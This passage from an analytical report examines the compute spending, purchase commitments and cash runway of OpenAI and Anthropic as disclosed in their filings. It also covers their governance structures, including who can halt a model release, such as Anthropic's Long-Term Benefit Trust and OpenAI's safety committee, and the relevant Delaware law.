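These figures are much less well confirmed than the audited statements. Zitron discussed them with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, and OpenAI and Microsoft both declined to comment to the newspaper. The Financial Times later verified the audited accounts, but not the Azure documents. Zitron also used Microsoft's 20% share to calculate that OpenAI's 2024 revenue was at least $2.47 billion, while the audited figure is $3.7 billion. He wrote that he couldn't see how OpenAI would reach $13 billion in 2025, but it did. The inference figures could still be right,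 but he misinterpreted something about the leaked revenue payments.

His separate leak about Anthropic is consistent with the company's later figures, though that is weak confirmation. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes his figure of $2.66 billion for Anthropic's Amazon bill in the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic later reported $4.38 billion of compute and infrastructure expense from all suppliers for those months. Because Anthropic was also buying from Google, any Amazon figure comfortably below $4.38 billion would have been consistent with that total.

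The leaked Azure figures and OpenAI's audited accounts may both be right if they define inference differently. The audited cost of revenue includes $6.05 billion for Microsoft for all of 2025, while the Azure figures show $8.67 billion of inference by September. If both are accurate and use the same prices, OpenAI recorded at least $2.6 billion of inference outside cost of revenue. Less than $0.6 billion of that could be in the Microsoft portions of marketing and administration, so at least $2 billion would have to be in R&D.

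The leaked inference figure may include some research compute, since reinforcement learning and generating training data also run on inference. A cloud company might label all of it inference, while OpenAI's accountants would call it research. Or the Azure documents may record usage at prices OpenAI didn't fully pay. If the leaked $3.77 billion is divided by Epoch's total for 2024, inference makes up 55% of compute spending instead of 26%.

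### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic's prospectus gives a total for compute and infrastructure expense, which OpenAI's leaked accounts do not. The total was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. The Indian Express reported that this was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. For all of 2025, the expense was $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating costs, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

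Anthropic doesn't break that total down by use. It runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides it among training, research and serving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But the prospectus puts the cost of revenue at $2.38 billion for the half-year, so serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute, and less if some of that cost wasn't for compute.

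Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude used no more than $640 million. Adding that amount raises the ceiling on serving to 34% and leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. This result, which required one extra number, is far tighter than anyone can get for OpenAI.

The filing also shows why Rolfes's June estimates of Anthropic's gross margin were too low. In the filed accounts, gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue) was 85% for the half-year. The compute figure he used for the first quarter matches the company's total compute expense, including training.

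Anthropic filed an amendment on 2 November with results through September. Its compute expense was $9.863 billion in the third quarter and $18.808 billion over the nine months, according to the profile of Anthropic (2026) by Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies. Sacra, The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* all report the expense as one figure, without breaking it down by use. CNN Chile adds that Anthropic assigns capacity to wherever it is most productive. Investors can repeat the ceiling calculation with the updated cost of revenue, but only the managers know the exact split.

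The third quarter also shows why a share of dollars can mislead. Anthropic said it returned to an operating loss mainly because of $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If accountants assign that capacity to serving because customer demand made it necessary, serving's share of spending rises. If they charge training and serving the same average price for chips, it rises less. The split of chip-hours might not have changed at all, and an investor could check that only with records of the work the chips did.

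Anthropic's serving share was at most 44% in the first half of 2025, so the ceiling fell by 17 points in a year. Revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of revenue a little more than doubled, so the drop doesn't mean Anthropic turned away from customers. Higher efficiency explains part of the slower growth in cost, and Tom's Hardware also notes that a chip shortage held serving costs down. Spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.93 billion. That increase matters more than the serving share to an investor who worries about how fast the models are advancing.

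### Why labs divide compute as they do

Dario Amodei offered an illustrative model on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in early 2026. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, half for training and half for serving users. The serving half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab has $50 billion left after paying for both halves.

The result depends on how much revenue each dollar of serving compute earns. Call that *r*, and let *s* be the serving share. A lab covers its whole compute bill when *r* × *s* is more than 1, so it needs a serving share of at least 1/*r*. Amodei's lab earns $3 per dollar and needs only a third of its compute for customers. The accounts allow a rough version of the same sum for the real companies, with cost of revenue standing in for serving compute:

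| | Revenue per dollar of serving cost | Serving share needed to cover compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's illustration | $3.00 | 33% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $6.84 | 15% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.74 | 57% |

Anthropic cleared its threshold easily and OpenAI fell far short on all the 2025 estimates. But clearing it doesn't make a company profitable, because the illustration leaves out staff, marketing and all other non-compute costs. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute bill by more than $7 billion in that half-year, and it still had an operating loss of $693 million after paying those costs.

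Labs book chips long before they know what customers will want. Anthropic links its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. According to Amodei, a lab that overestimates demand makes a loss and uses its spare chips for research, while one that underestimates it makes a profit but leaves its researchers short of compute. The split that investors see in the accounts therefore partly reflects forecasting errors rather than strategy.

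Amodei argued that putting nearly all compute into training would bring diminishing returns. Moving from 50% to 70% of a fixed supply gives researchers only 1.4 times as much compute, and models improve roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the gain is small. The same chips might do more for the company by serving customers. This argument is sensible for an ordinary product, but it's weaker if a slightly better model takes most of the market, or if the extra research helps AI systems do the next round of research. Anthropic's business plan relies on the second possibility.

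According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has also said in an interview that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. Outside analysts tend to take a similar view. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, lists the percentage of compute that earns money among the main variables for Anthropic's margin, and expects that percentage to rise. It may, but over the past year Anthropic's finances improved greatly even as the upper limit on that percentage fell, because revenue per dollar of serving compute rose from a little over $1 to almost $7. An investor who pressed Anthropic in early 2025 to move chips from research to serving customers would have been asking it to sell more of a service that barely covered its cost.

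Research can lower the cost of serving users. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency. Development compute used to achieve such savings later reduces the cost of revenue, so the two categories aren't fully independent.

### Profit without training costs

Labs have sometimes encouraged investors to look at profit before training costs. For example, OpenAI's projections for its 2024 funding round left training costs out of some profit calculations, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position*.

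There's a decent case for leaving training out of a measure of profit. Training a model resembles building a factory, in that the money is spent before any sales come in. A lab that spends five times as much on next year's model as on this year's will report a loss even if every model eventually earns back its cost. Prospective investors want to know whether customers pay more than it costs to serve them. They can judge that from a measure that excludes training, or in nearly the same way from the cost of revenue.

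A model may have only a few months to earn back what it cost to develop. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month after serving costs, so that it breaks even in five months. If customers leave for a better model after four, the lab loses $200 million on it. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1: Finance Takeaways*, a newsletter for finance staff, notes that model versions released within the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Some of those customers would have stayed with an older model if there had been no new one. Still, a lab that stopped training would probably not keep its revenue for long, so it is hard to treat the recurring cost of training as optional.

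When the newsletter OnlyCFO counted half of Anthropic's R&D as a direct cost, a share it says is arbitrary, the company's gross margin for the first half of 2026 fell from about 85% to 55.5%. Counting all of R&D would leave about 26%. OpenAI would still have lost $1.7 billion on operations in 2025 without any of its $19.18 billion in R&D costs, which include salaries as well as training, so excluding training alone couldn't have made that year profitable.

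Epoch's work on final runs points to another problem with calculating profit per model. If final runs were at most a third of R&D compute, charging each model only for its final run leaves out most of what it cost to develop. The cost of failed experiments has to be counted too. A manager who wants the models to look profitable can also move borderline costs, such as staff use or idle chips, from serving to training, and every dollar moved raises profit before training costs by a dollar.

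Anthropic's adjusted measure is more conservative than OpenAI's was because it doesn't exclude training costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had adjusted operating income of $2.5 billion and an official operating loss of $567 million. The adjustment excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, which included about $2 billion for matching employees' donations. The adjusted figure still overstates Anthropic's profitability, because share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders. It uses no cash, but it reduces the portion of the company each of them owns.

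Listed companies have less freedom than private ones in how they present adjusted figures. US rules require them to show the closest official figure beside an adjusted one, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, have warned that leaving out normal, recurring cash costs can mislead investors. A lab that releases a new model every few months would find it hard to argue that training is not such a cost. In a private pitch, an investor has to ask for the reconciliation between the adjusted and official figures, and should also ask for the total compute expense.

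## Weighing years of compute purchases against revenue and cash

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for about $895 billion of future spending, nearly 50 times its compute bill for the first nine months of the year. Some of the contracts run until 2045. Little of this spending counts as debt, so an investor who reads only the income statement and balance sheet would miss most of it.

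### Booking capacity before it exists

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy or lease future capacity. Labs sign these contracts early because suppliers need time to build data centres and fill them with chips. Even so, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had underestimated its compute needs in the past (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

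Labs often promise to pay for computing capacity whether or not they use it. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay the difference if it spends less. It can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to meet its obligations.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is easier to leave. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which should happen in December 2026, according to the prospectus as quoted by Hindustan Times. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. That helps Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX owns xAI, a rival lab, and could take the chips back.

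Some contracts depend on whether the supplier can build the capacity. Nscale, a smaller cloud company, bills Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered, and it hadn't secured financing when Anthropic listed. Lambda, another smaller cloud company, missed a deadline for leasing a site, so Anthropic may end $34.9 billion of their contract. Nick Patience described both problems in a note on the day of the listing. If a contract is cancelled, Anthropic saves money but loses the chips it was counting on.

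Anthropic's longest commitments are for power and buildings. Some run for 20 years, with prices that rise annually and no cap on the fuel costs it has to cover. Its chip leases from Broadcom last five years, so it will need several generations of chips over the life of a 20-year power contract.

### Why the balance sheet shows little debt

The liabilities on a company's balance sheet are mostly what it owes for things it has already received. If a lab agrees now to buy cloud services next year, the supplier hasn't delivered anything, so under US accounting rules the lab describes the commitment in a note to its accounts and records no liability.

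A lease goes on the balance sheet when the owner makes the chips or building available. Suppose a lab signs a five-year lease in 2026 at $1 billion a year, for chips that arrive in 2028. It records nothing until 2028, when it records a lease liability of about $4 billion, the value of the five payments discounted at 8% interest. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases start between 2026 and 2028, so its balance sheet will show much larger lease liabilities by then.

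Anthropic itself spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Landlords, chip lessors and cloud companies paid for most of the rest of the construction, and lenders financed them partly on the basis of Anthropic's promised payments. One company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found the details of that debt spread across four other companies' filings.

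### What the published totals count

Between late September and early November, reports put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion, then at up to $807 billion, then at $895 billion. Anthropic signed more contracts during the autumn, but much of the difference comes from what each total includes. The table shows the first two totals, in billions of dollars, with the exit terms that Tom's Hardware collected from the October prospectus.

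| Supplier | September draft | October prospectus | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | 161.2 | Only on default |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | Only on Google's material breach |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | Only on Amazon's material breach |
| SpaceX | 84.5 | 120.5 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | On Microsoft's material breach, or for undelivered capacity |
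| AMD | 20 | 20 | Only on AMD's material breach, but no fixed amount |
| Nscale | | 44.6 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | | 41.3 | $34.9 billion if Lambda has no site in time |
| More Google-designed chips, 2028–2031 | | 125–150 | Not stated |
| Total | 518 | 782–807 | |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that the $518 billion comes from a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters saw. Anthropic told investors that about 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts add up to $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80% of the total.

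IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes the $807 billion estimate to MarketWatch, and Tom's Hardware reached the same upper figure. Up to $150 billion of that total is only an estimate of future purchases. Most of the remaining increase over the draft comes from Nscale, Lambda and a larger SpaceX deal. Applying the old 80% to the new total would overstate the strict part, because the same four contracts make up only 53% of $807 billion. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gives a narrower tally of at least $475 billion, which includes the cloud contracts but not chip leases.

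Anthropic published a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) says the total covers purchases and leases, nearly all for data centres and chips, and excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion of later Google-designed chips. Without those chips, the October column comes to $657 billion, so Anthropic's total includes about $238 billion that the press hadn't counted. A higher minimum with Google accounts for about $7 billion of that. Much of the rest is probably long contracts for power and buildings, and some may be interest on the leases.

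About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, in firmer contracts. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

OpenAI's reported $665 billion is harder to interpret. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI*, takes the figure from press reports of the company's apparently unaudited financial statements dated 31 March 2026. It covers long-term access to chips, power and data centres from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and projects such as Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture with partners. The same press reports show no debt and less than $750 million of lease obligations. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had also signed leases that hadn't begun, or how much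 of the $665 billion it could cancel.

The comparison between the two labs also depends on the dates used. At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. These figures overlap, so it owed at most $587 billion, less than the $665 billion OpenAI had reportedly promised three months earlier. Anthropic's November total was higher, at $895 billion, but OpenAI's commitments still look larger relative to sales. They equal between 16 and 17 years of OpenAI's revenue at its reported third-quarter rate, while Anthropic's November total equals about 13 years of its own.

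### How long Anthropic's cash would last

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The November share sale and private placement brought in another $117.6 billion before bankers' fees, for a total of about $249 billion. Estimates of around $237 billion leave out the extra shares the banks bought under their option.

The Tech Portal reported that $69.8 billion of the commitments fall due within 12 months of 30 September. If Anthropic's revenue stopped and it had no other expenses, its cash would cover about three and a half years of payments at that rate.

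In a more realistic case, revenue stays at its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Besides compute, Anthropic has to pay for staff, marketing and other operating costs. These came to about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $18.4 billion a year, excluding share-based pay and the non-cash donations.

Anthropic's committed payments rise after the first year. It owes about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first year. The remaining $377.7 billion is due over the next three and a quarter years, or about $116 billion a year if the payments are spread evenly. Tom's Hardware, using a different method, estimated that the five largest contracts alone would cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything.

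| Billions of dollars a year | October 2026 to September 2027 | October 2027 to December 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, if it stays flat | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Committed payments | 69.8 | 116.2 |
| Other cash costs | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Shortfall | 20.4 | 66.8 |

At the first year's rate, $249 billion would last 12 years. But with the later payments included, Anthropic would use up about $237 billion by the end of 2030, leaving only about $12 billion. This rough estimate leaves out taxes, interest earned on the cash and any compute Anthropic hasn't yet ordered, and it assumes the conditional contracts go ahead. Ending the SpaceX contract alone could save about $37 billion a year.

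Flat revenue is a pessimistic assumption for a company whose sales grew 47% in one quarter. To cover the later payments and today's other costs, Anthropic needs about $135 billion a year in revenue, twice its third-quarter rate. It was projecting $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. If that forecast is right, the company can pay its suppliers without drawing on its cash.

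But customers haven't promised to buy that much. Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut back or leave with little notice. Kahn reported that Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver in June. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners expects the company to make a profit within a quarter or two and then return to losses. Investors also supplied most of its cash. Waters (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, puts cash from operations at $6.57 billion and cash from financing at $110.74 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If revenue disappoints, Anthropic may need more money from those investors when they are least willing to provide it.

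After 2030, the signed contracts come to only about $30 billion a year. The full bill will be higher, because the five-year chip leases will be ending and Anthropic will have to replace the chips or offer less service.

### Do the commitments force a lab to keep training?

None of the reported terms oblige Anthropic to train models. Google and Amazon get their minimum payments whether Anthropic uses the chips for training, uses them to serve customers or leaves them idle. Anthropic needs revenue, and serving customers brings it in directly.

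If the lab stopped training new models and used all its compute to serve customers, it would have to sell about twice as much as it does now, at today's prices, to reach $135 billion a year. It would have plenty of chips for that, since serving probably takes no more than about a third of its compute now. But if competition cut prices by 80%, it would have to sell ten times as much. The plan's success depends on whether customers still want the models, and at what price.

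There is evidence of unmet demand. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits may exist to sell more expensive plans, but a lab with spare chips could loosen them and probably sell more straight away.

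Demand would be much less likely to hold for years if Anthropic were the only lab to stop, because most of its revenue comes from its newest models. Its existing customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier, but they were getting better models throughout that year, so nobody can tell how much they would have spent on the old ones.

A pause that also covered its rivals would be easier to afford. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of what businesses spend on language model APIs, according to Observer. If both stopped improving their models, most of those customers would have fewer alternatives. But they could still switch between the two, and both labs would have spare chips and a reason to cut prices.

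Anthropic can use its chips fairly interchangeably. It has built software that spreads work across chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Training a large model needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them. A lab can usually serve a model on much smaller groups of chips, so it can use a training cluster to serve customers, though it wastes some of what it paid for the links. Using serving chips for training can be harder. OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, is designed for inference, and a lab that bought many such chips would find it difficult to use them for a big training run.

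Renting unwanted chips to someone else is a poorer option. Anthropic's largest commitments are for Google's chips. Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA said these are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer users can run their software on them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Reported rents fell even for Nvidia's popular H100, from nearly $8 an hour in early 2024 to about $1.70 in late 2025, before recovering to roughly $2.35 by March 2026.

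The commitments push a lab to keep training, mainly because it has to double its sales and new models are the surest way it knows to do that. When sales are weak, research on idle chips also costs little extra, because the lab has to pay for them anyway. An investor who expects falling demand to slow development could therefore be wrong for quite a while, at least until the lab runs low on cash. The SpaceX contract will test this from March 2027, when Anthropic can give up a large amount of capacity at short notice. If sales disappoint and it keeps the chips anyway, it probably wants them for research.

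## Finding out who can overrule investors on safety

A lab that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute has strong reasons to keep releasing models. To find out whether anyone could still stop a release, an investor has to read the lab's charter, which creates the company and sets out the rights of each class of shares. Delaware calls this document the certificate of incorporation, and anyone can buy a copy from the state.

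### How to read a lab's charter

Charters rarely mention training runs or model releases. Under section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board manages the company unless the charter provides otherwise, so by default the board can approve or stop either one. Boards leave most such decisions to the chief executive, but they can take them back. The power to elect and remove directors therefore matters most, because anyone who can replace a majority of the board can eventually get a different decision about a model.

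An investor should also look for exceptions to the board's authority. Some charters forbid certain actions without the consent of one class of shareholders, and some boards let a committee act alone. The rules for amending the charter matter too, because anyone who can amend it can remove its safeguards.

Other powers are in private agreements. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that earlier versions of the company's charter referred to a secret list of matters that needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by holders of preferred shares, which venture funds usually buy. A bare majority chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have fallen just short of 61% on a board of five (60%) or seven (57%). Outsiders don't know whether the list covered training or releases, and the charter no longer contains this rule.

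Safety policies are easier to change than charters because a company can rewrite them without asking its shareholders. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Anthropic, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic later rewrote that policy. On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). His promise, which may well be sincere, doesn't give anyone else the power to stop a model.

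### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates the right to profit from the right to vote more thoroughly than most companies do.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic investors | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
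| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they couldn't change the result of an election "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. Class A and Class F holders now vote together on that seat and those held by Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the founders have most of the votes, so outside investors have lost the only seat they had filled themselves.

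Class N shares keep companies that sell to Anthropic or compete with it from voting on how it is run. They generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so if Google sold its Class N shares, the buyer would get votes that Google never had. A supplier can still put pressure on Anthropic through its contracts.

Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how to use the Class F share. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder, isn't a member. The individual holdings that Waters lists add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven at the end of September, including some stock options and shares they vote on behalf of others. That is roughly 9% of the company on a fully diluted basis. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without special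 voting rights, the founders would have had a limited voice once public shareholders arrived. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the Class F vote.

The founders can use that vote to elect three directors or block a merger, but not to order a training run. Their day-to-day power over models comes from their jobs at the company, and the board can remove them from those jobs.

### What the trust can do

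The Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to work through the board to stop a release. The trustees could ask the four directors they elect to vote for a delay. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could order the delay or dismiss the chief executive. The trust can't dismiss him itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), the lawyers who designed the trust mention a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, but no veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Unless Anthropic has added a veto since 2023, that power comes from the trust's control over directors.

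The trustees have better access to information than most investors do. Morley and colleagues explain that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. A trustee could reasonably ask how much compute goes to development, and Anthropic would find it harder to refuse a trustee than a venture fund.

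The trustees' independence is less clear. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That could matter in a dispute about a model, because trustees without technical knowledge would depend on the company's own researchers to explain the test results.

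Empty seats can also cancel out the trust's majority. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, according to loops. An investor therefore needs to check how many seats the trust is entitled to fill and how many of those are filled.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also has a safety and risk committee. The committee can examine a model more closely than the full board has time to, but its members are directors whom the founders or the trust can replace.

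### How the founders could override the trust

Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust could therefore veto the loss of its Class T powers unless another document removed that right.

Under the 2023 arrangements, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew over time. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe that protected stockholders' interests, but critics saw it as a serious weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that its terms could leave it without real power even if nobody intended this. In June, Fortune (2026) described the investors' power as a "kill switch".

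In the charter in force by October, loops found nothing that let shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other share classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that, after the listing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees probably vote on this through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. If he is right, the listing transferred the failsafe from investors to people who work at the company. To check this, a reader would need to know how large a majority of employees it takes, and whether the founders can act before the trustees can replace directors.

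The founders' control could also end. A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, the Class F share loses its special votes over a transition period. If only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote.

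After that, public shareholders would have much more say over three of the seven board seats, and the trust would still elect the other four. Anthropic plans to have a staggered board by then, with only some directors up for election each year, so a new investor would need more than one annual meeting to replace all the directors that shareholders elect. The trust would probably gain the most from the founders' departure, since the founders could no longer join with employees to overrule it.

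### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, on 28 October 2025. A charity called the OpenAI Foundation controls it. At the time, the Foundation owned about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, though later funding rounds will have changed those percentages. The Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake, because it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Microsoft's stake gives it a claim on OpenAI's value but no right to choose a director.

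OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they supervise charities in the states where it is incorporated and based. They agreed on several terms that bear on safety:

- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can go as far as halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company. He can attend its board meetings as an observer and receive its safety information.
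- When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who weren't also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI's published terms give a named committee direct power to stop a release, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to go through directors. However, the terms don't expressly mention halting a training run. The committee might be able to stop one through its general oversight of safety practices, but OpenAI's managers could dispute that. This gap matters to investors worried about what happens inside the lab, because a model can be dangerous before release and most of OpenAI's compute probably goes to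 development.

Most of the Foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board when the agreement took effect. To overrule the company on most matters, they would have to overrule a board they belonged to. The safety committee is somewhat more independent because of Kolter's position.

The attorneys general provide a check on OpenAI that Anthropic lacks, although the agreement could change. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the terms. They could refuse, and they have no financial interest in the listing.

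### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

The other leading labs belong to companies whose founders control the votes. Elon Musk holds SpaceX shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has more than half at Meta, though he owns less than 15% of its shares.

These founders can decide who sits on the board, and their companies have no separate safety body with powers like those of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee. Google DeepMind has councils that review safety, but their members work for the company. Meta set up an independent Oversight Board that can overrule it on individual posts on its social networks, but the board has no say over whether Meta trains or releases a model.

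An investor who wants a pause at one of these companies has to persuade its founders or the managers they support. A founder who decided to pause would face very little opposition. Musk could halt a training run at xAI, and shareholders who disliked the decision couldn't vote him out.

### What Delaware law allows directors to do

Even in an ordinary Delaware company, directors can usually delay a product for safety reasons. Courts rarely second-guess an honest, informed business decision, and directors can argue that an unsafe model would bring lawsuits and drive customers away. But the directors have to connect the delay to the shareholders' long-term interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Craigslist's controlling founders couldn't defend a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, by saying the company existed to serve its community rather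 than to make money for its shareholders.

Section 365 requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it materially affects, but it doesn't say how much weight each should get. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, describes its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

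A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board reads test results showing that a new model can help people break into power stations, and delays its release by four months, losing $10 billion in sales. The directors have studied the evidence and have a sensible reason to wait, so they've met the duty if none of them has a conflict of interest, even if another board would have released the model with extra safeguards.

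The same test would probably protect a board that approved the release. If the directors read the results, heard from the safety team and decided that the safeguards were good enough, a court wouldn't ask whether they had struck the best balance. They would be at much greater legal risk if they approved the release without looking at the results, because their decision would have been uninformed.

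Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing investors' interests against others, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. Dario Amodei therefore wouldn't automatically lose the law's protection if he voted for a release while holding a large stake, but he might if he had a private deal with a customer waiting for the model.

Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. The shareholders who bring the case must own at least 2% of the company between them or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The difference is enormous for companies of this size:

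| Company | Holding needed to sue over the balance |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic while private, at a valuation of $965 billion | About $19 billion |
| Anthropic since its listing | $2 million, or about 16,000 shares at $126 each |
| OpenAI while private, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion | $25 billion |

Listing therefore gave many funds and some wealthy individuals a right that only the largest investors had before. People who might be harmed by a model but own no shares still can't sue over the balance, because section 365 also provides that directors owe them no duty on account of their interests.

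Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI may lawfully give up profit to delay a model. On safety matters, the terms agreed with the attorneys general bar OpenAI's directors from considering profit at all. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, NDTV Profit reports, so shareholders would find it hard to claim they were surprised. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's status. The shares have risen a lot since the listing, so that status evidently hasn't put off enough buyers to hold the price down.

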